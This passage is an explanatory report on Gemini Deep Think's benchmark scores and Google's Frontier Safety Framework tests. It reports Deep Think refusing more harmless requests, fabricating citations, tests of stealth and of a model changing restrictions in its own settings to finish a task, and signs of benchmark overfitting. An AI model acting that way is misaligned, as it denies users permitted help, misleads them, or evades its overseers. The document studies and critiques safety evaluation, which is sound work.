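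The February table instead has harder science tests. In the theory exam of the International Physics Olympiad, school students solve long problems by deriving formulas and calculating results over many steps. The chemistry exam has similar problems about reactions, structures and quantities. CMT-Benchmark has research-type problems, well beyond school level, in condensed matter theory, which studies how large numbers of particles behave together in materials.

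Deep Think scored 87.7% on the physics exam, compared with 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 71.6% for Opus 4.6 and 70.5% for GPT-5.2. In chemistry it scored 82.8%, compared with 72.0% for GPT-5.2 and 69.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. It also had the highest CMT-Benchmark score in the table, at 50.5%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 41.0% and Gemini 3 Pro at 39.5%.

Google calls the two Olympiad results gold-medal level "on the written sections", which leaves out the laboratory exam that makes up 40% of students' marks in both contests. Google names no outside markers for these exams, whereas official coordinators marked the 2025 mathematics proofs. The exams had also been public for about seven months.

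Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, rates its contestants on an Elo scale, like chess players. A contestant rated d points above another should beat them with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Deep Think's rating was 3455, above the 3000 at which Codeforces awards its "legendary grandmaster" title. Gemini 3 Pro's was 2512, and a difference of 943 points means Deep Think should beat it about 99.6% of the time.

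Google's model card for 3.1 Pro has no score for Codeforces or the three science tests, so the table can't show how much of these leads came from the mode. LiveCodeBench Pro allows a rough estimate for programming, because it also uses Elo ratings and draws some of its problems from Codeforces. On that test, 3.1 Pro scored 448 points higher than 3 Pro. If its Codeforces rating rose by a similar amount, the new base model accounts for a little under half of Deep Think's lead. The remaining 500 points or so would come from the mode, a much more impressive gain than any on Humanity's Last Exam. Contest programming suits parallel attempts well because it rewards finding one approach that works.

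### Who ran the tests, and with what tools

Only the ARC-AGI-2 result was independently verified. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) says Google calculated Deep Think's score on Humanity's Last Exam itself but took Gemini 3 Pro's from Scale AI's leaderboard. Differences in prompts or marking could easily explain part of a gap of a few points.

Google also ran some of the competitors' models. It left out Opus 4.6's results on the mathematics and chemistry Olympiads because the model returned empty responses, and GPT-5.2's result on Codeforces because the connection to OpenAI's service kept timing out. Leaving out failed runs is fairer than counting them as zeros, but similar faults could have lowered scores that Google did report, and readers cannot check whether they did.

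It is unclear whether Deep Think used tools to get its August 2025 scores. Google took its own models' scores from the Gemini app and said that it compared models only "without additional tool calls enabled". But Deep Think had built-in code execution and web search in the app, as Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* also notes. Google may have switched these off for its tests, or it may not have counted built-in tools as additional. Tools could make a large difference to scores on a fact-heavy test such as Humanity's Last Exam.

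Epoch AI, a research group, ran the main outside test of the August version. Its researchers manually tested Deep Think in the app on all of FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very difficult mathematics problems. They also tried selected problems from other benchmarks. They noticed several false citations. Some of the sources did not exist, and others did not contain the results that Deep Think attributed to them. FrontierMath checks only final answers, so this fault would not affect a model's score. Aletheia made the same kind of error when it cited a 1992 theorem that could not be traced.

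### Signs of ARC puzzles in the training data

While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used ARC's colours for digits, although the foundation sends models only grids of digits and doesn't mention ARC or colours. Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called the digit 6 magenta. Its training data evidently included ARC material, and the model recognised the format.

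This doesn't show that Deep Think had seen the hidden puzzles. The foundation publishes 1,000 training puzzles for developers to use, and people discuss them widely online. But the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public evaluation set, and the foundation believes that models are now "overfitting" to ARC-AGI-2, meaning they score higher on it than their general ability would justify. The foundation could not tell whether developers were doing this on purpose or how much it raised the scores.

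Later results fit that concern. Between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, the ARC-AGI-2 score rose by 46 points, while Humanity's Last Exam rose by 6.9 and GPQA Diamond by 2.4. A real advance in abstract reasoning could also produce uneven gains, and 3.1 Pro improved substantially on some other tests, including by 27 points on web research. Still, the 84.6% score is weaker evidence that Deep Think can handle unfamiliar problems than the benchmark's design would suggest.

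### ARC-AGI-2 and its successor in late 2026

Deep Think's 84.6% was just short of the foundation's 85% target. Ordinary models soon scored higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on 9 June 2026 and GPT-5.6 at 92.5% a month later. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's lighter and cheaper line of models, matched Deep Think's 84.6%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2%. GPT-6.2's score disproved the prediction of one contributor to the forum discussion of the human baseline, who was surprised by Deep Think's result and had said no system would ever score above 95%.

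The successor, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must discover the goal and the rules by acting, and the score depends partly on how few actions this takes. Models took even less time to solve it. In late July, the best score on the foundation's list was about 30%, from Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 reached 99.95% at the start of September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

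The software around the model also made a large difference on this test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own notes from turn to turn, and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's system for preserving its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes the two kinds of result separately. Its list for June to November 2026 includes seven Google models but no version of Deep Think.

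## Safety tests of Deep Think and how Google reported them

A system that helps scientists with hard problems might also help someone plan an attack. Google DeepMind tests its strongest models for such abilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules it first published in May 2024 and has revised three times since. It published detailed results for the first released version of Deep Think but much less about the later ones.

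### Critical capability levels and alert thresholds

The Framework covers CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation. It also covers misalignment, the risk that a model works against the people meant to control it. For each area, Google sets one or more critical capability levels (CCLs). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) defines a CCL as a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

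Google tests models only from time to time, so it also sets alert thresholds below the CCLs. Suppose a single scale measured a dangerous ability, with the CCL at 100, and models gained at most 20 points between rounds of testing. If the alert threshold is 80 and a model scores 79, its successor should still score below 100 at the next round. Real thresholds depend partly on expert judgement and not on one number, but the reasoning is the same. This reasoning fails if ability rises faster than expected, and a mode like Deep Think can raise it suddenly without a new base model.

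When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and plans a response. Under version 2.0 of the Framework, in force in August 2025, Google DeepMind could delay a release until adequate safeguards were in place. If a model reaches a CCL for misuse, an internal body must accept a "safety case", an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, before the model is released.

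### The August 2025 results on weapons

Google published its model card for 2.5 Deep Think on release day. It had run the full set of tests because the model differed so much from earlier versions of 2.5 Pro. The tests used a preliminary version of the Deep Think algorithm, which had a slightly different prompt and handled long outputs less well. Google did not believe that these differences affected its conclusions.

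The most serious finding concerned CBRN weapons. Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry, but such tests show only that a model has some of the knowledge an attacker would need. Google therefore asked eight internal and seven external experts to examine what a poorly resourced attacker would have to do at each stage, and how much the model could help. They judged that it gave substantial help with some steps compared with web search. They differed on how likely an attack was to succeed without the model.

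These were the opinions of 15 people, not measurements of what anyone achieved with the model. Outside groups ran their own tests but had only interim results by the release. They found some answers specific enough to act on, but also occasional errors that only an expert would notice. Such errors limit the danger from novices, who would probably follow the bad advice along with the good.

Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold, and it could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL. It released the model with safeguards meant for that possibility:

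- Google trained the model not to give dangerous answers and added further protections around it.
- An automated system reviewed usage after the fact and passed suspicious cases to people, including CBRN specialists.
- Google could disable the accounts of users who seriously misused the model.
- Testers kept trying to get around the protections so that Google could fix weaknesses.

Google also counted its usage limits as a protection, because making a weapon would take many exchanges with the model and monitoring could detect the attempt at each one. The tight daily limit on prompts therefore improved safety, whatever Google's main reason for it. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. The card gives no figures for how often the safeguards stopped a determined tester, which is the evidence an outsider would most want.

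Deep Think also refused more harmless requests than 2.5 Pro. It scored 9.9 percentage points lower on an automated test of following instructions while staying safe, which Google attributes to excessive refusals. On a separate test, violations of Google's content rules in text fell by 16.3 points. Google does not say whether the CBRN safeguards caused any of the extra refusals.

### Cyberattacks, AI research and deception in August 2025

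In the cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Deep Think did well on student-level tasks, but of those at the level of an experienced professional, it solved only 3 of 13 in one set and 4 of 12 in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Deep Think was also above it but did not reach the CCL.

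Google counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. It allowed 10 attempts at each hard task in the first set and 50 in the second. A model that fails a task 10 times could still succeed on up to about 26% of attempts (at 95% confidence), but after 50 failures that maximum falls to about 6%. The eight unsolved tasks in the second set are therefore much stronger evidence of a real limit on the model's abilities than the ten unsolved tasks in the first.

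Google tested Deep Think's ability to do AI research on five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take people several hours each. A score of 1 matches a human expert's solution, and Deep Think averaged 0.96. These tasks are easier than most real research because they need little background. Ordinary 2.5 Pro performed about as well overall, so the mode seems to have added little here. The relevant CCLs require a model to fully automate AI research or substantially speed up its progress, and Google judged that Deep Think was below both.

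Google tested Deep Think for two abilities related to deception. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting in which the model is running, and stealth is the ability to pursue a goal without an overseer noticing. Deep Think passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth. Google left out a fifth stealth test that earlier models had passed and assumed that Deep Think would pass it too. The tests measure what a model can do when someone gives it such a goal, so they don't show whether Deep Think would deceive anyone unprompted.

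### The later verdict on weapons

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met" by 2.5 Deep Think, which had been an open question in August. The report does not describe that analysis or give its completion date. It also puts the newer Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold for CBRN.

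Google changed the definition of the CCL between 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, so their results don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous. In August, a model reached the CCL if it could give a poorly resourced attacker significant help with scientific methods and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Under version 3.0 of the Framework, from September 2025, a model has to help attackers with low to medium resources in a set of reference scenarios, and this help has to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

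The old definition was about ability, and the new one is about expected harm, which also depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Suppose a model doubles a group's chance of success from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The group's ability has arguably doubled, but the expected harm from one attempt has risen by only a ten-thousandth of the harm from a successful attack. Whether the total expected harm is severe depends on how many groups would try. But the new definition is stricter in one respect, because it also counts attackers with moderate resources.

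Gemini 3 Pro did better than 2.5 Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions, especially those about cloning, and showed no significant change on a virology test, so there is no sign in the scores that it knew less. But experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found that it mainly saved time, whereas the experts in August had found that 2.5 Deep Think helped substantially with some steps. The difference could come from the models, since Gemini 3 Pro was not running in Deep Think mode, or from the experts and scenarios. Google DeepMind argues that the revised Framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, which may well be right. But Google has not said whether 2.5 Deep Think would have reached the new alert threshold, so the two verdicts cannot be directly compared.

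In the cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks in Google's second set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google had reported only 4 for 2.5 Deep Think in August. Google made up to 200 attempts per task in the later tests, which could explain the difference. It had built 13 more realistic tasks, each requiring a complete attack in several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro was above the alert threshold, but Google judged it to be below the CCL.

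### December's statement and February's missing report

Google released Gemini 3 Pro but held back its Deep Think mode for further safety testing. When the mode reached subscribers in December 2025, Google reported only that the findings were consistent with those for Gemini 3 Pro. This implies that Deep Think was below the alert threshold for CBRN and above the one for cyberattacks. Google published no scores, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the mode added in any area.

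Google released the February 2026 upgrade without even a safety document. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, asked whether he had missed one. In a post quoted by Zvi, he wrote that after such a jump in capabilities it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". He was more concerned that a company that publishes its risks attracts criticism it might escape by publishing nothing.

Google corrected its first response. In Zvi's paraphrase, Google said the Framework did not technically require new tests for the upgrade, but it had run some anyway and would share the results soon. Zvi was glad of the tests but said both the delay and the claim that they weren't required were unacceptable.

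That claim is hard to reconcile with the Framework. Google DeepMind promised a further risk assessment when a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and it listed benchmarks as one way to identify such a change. Deep Think's score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, had nearly doubled in two months. The rule did not limit the increase to dangerous skills, though Google could reply that such puzzles have little to do with weapons or hacking. The upgrade also ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a base model that Google had not yet released separately.

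The Framework commits Google to assess its models but sets no deadline for public reports. Even for a model that reaches a CCL and poses a serious unmitigated risk, Google says only that it aims to inform governments. So Google could have followed its own rules on testing and still published nothing in February.

Google had faced a similar complaint over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model underlying the first Deep Think. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that critics thought Google appeared to violate voluntary commitments from 2023 by releasing a preview of the model before publishing its safety report. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

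### Brown's argument about inference compute

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had missed the real problem. In posts that Zvi quotes, he argued that "intelligence is a function of inference compute", so a model has no fixed level of ability for a safety test to measure. Anyone willing to build software around existing models and spend more could already go well beyond Deep Think. Most companies designed their safety frameworks around 2023, before inference compute made such a difference. Brown suggested asking what a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of computation and good software around it.

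The budget matters because a larger one allows more attempts. If a model breaks into a system on 1% of independent attempts and each attempt costs $1, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with $10 but over 99.99% with $1,000. A safety test with the smaller budget would make the model look nearly harmless. An attacker can also see immediately which attempt succeeded.

Brown reasoned that if Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, adding Deep Think would probably have changed little beyond giving casual users easier access to a good set-up. Zvi replied that this didn't excuse Google. If outsiders could already build something as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such a system from the start, and if they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. An attacker would also have to work out how to spend $1,000 usefully, and a finished product removes that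 work.

Zvi's reply is convincing, especially for weapons. A novice who gets 1,000 answers to a difficult scientific question may be unable to tell which is correct, so repeated attempts help much less than they do in hacking. A mode that is better at comparing and correcting its own answers could reduce that difficulty.

Both men also mistakenly thought at the time that the upgrade was Gemini 3 Pro with better software around it, and Zvi learned only later that it used 3.1 Pro. Brown's conclusion about this release therefore doesn't hold, but his general argument doesn't depend on it. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposes that developers publish curves showing how performance changes with computation instead of single scores, and that safety frameworks account for realistic heavy use.

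### What Google reported on 19 February

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported the promised results a week after the upgrade. Google had run a full evaluation of 3.1 Pro, focusing on Deep Think mode. The table compares these results with the two earlier sets.

| Area | 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
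| CBRN | At alert threshold; CCL not ruled out until later | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold |
| Cyberattacks | At alert threshold, below CCL | At alert threshold, below CCL | No more capable than 3.1 Pro alone, which was at alert threshold and below CCL |
| AI research (human reference = 1) | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Situational awareness | 3 of 11 tests | 3 of 11 tests | Nearly 100% success on three tests that no earlier model solved consistently; mixed on others |
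| Stealth | 1 of 4 tests | 1 of 4 tests | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |
| Manipulation | Not among the areas tested | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold |

The February CBRN result is the most useful for understanding the change of definition, because Google assessed Deep Think under the newer Framework. Gemini 3.1 Deep Think very likely knows at least as much science as 2.5 Deep Think, yet only the older system reached an alert threshold. The revised definition probably explains much of the difference. Google's descriptions also became less reassuring between November and February. It called Gemini 3 Pro's information accurate and "occasionally actionable", but said the newer model's information in Deep Think mode could be "highly accurate and actionable". In both cases, Google found that the instructions were not novel or complete enough to reach the CCL.

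In cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than 3.1 Pro alone once Google accounted for the cost of computation. Even with a lot of computation, its results did not suggest greater ability. A likely explanation is that many cheap attempts work better than a few expensive ones when success is easy to recognise. Google's test was close to the kind Brown wanted, although the company published neither the curve nor the budgets.

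The research score rose from 1.04 for ordinary Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27 for Deep Think, but Deep Think also used a new base model, so the gain reflects both the model and the mode. One task was to speed up a program that trains a language model. Deep Think cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds of the human solution. Google says the average score remained below the alert threshold but doesn't say what the threshold is, so readers can't tell whether 1.27 is close to it.

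To test for manipulation, Google measured whether conversations with a model changed people's beliefs more than reading flashcards did. The largest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of the flashcard readers had changed their minds, for example, that ratio would mean that about 47% of the people who talked to the model changed theirs.

The situational-awareness results changed most. In some of these tests, the model has to notice a restriction in its own settings and change it to finish the task. Deep Think mode succeeded almost every time on three tests that earlier models had failed, but its stealth had not improved. According to Google's analysis, a model needs both situational awareness and stealth to cause severe harm this way. Even reaching the misalignment CCL would have had no fixed consequences under version 3.0 of the Framework, because Google described that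 part as illustrative. A commenter on *Google Strengthens Its Safety Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave this as the main reason for thinking version 3.0 was worse than version 2.0, but admitted they had not read it carefully.

The February card summarises all this in about two pages. It leaves out the numbers of experts and attempts that Google had given in August, and it doesn't describe any outside tests for severe risks. For more detail, it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which Google wrote before 3.1 Pro existed. Zvi thought the summary was much better than nothing but still "rather unacceptable" for a frontier model. After the Framework's next revision in April, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to safety* still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

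### The April 2026 revision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) addresses both parts of the February dispute. It adds inference compute to the things Google tries to supply in its tests, so that the tests reflect the systems people are likely to build. This partly follows Brown's proposal, but Google does not commit to a budget or to publishing curves.

The revision also introduces "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons. Another covers situational awareness and stealth, with almost the same wording as the old, illustrative CCL. A model that reaches this new level now triggers periodic assessments of the remaining risk, including risk from Google's internal use.

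Version 3.1 gives Google more discretion on the question Calvin raised. A material increase in performance is no longer enough to require a full reassessment of a later version of a model. Google must also believe that the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 gave that possibility as the reason for reassessing a model, but didn't make it a separate condition. The new wording would make Google's February position much easier to defend, because Google could accept that Deep Think had improved greatly and still conclude that the earlier assessment held.
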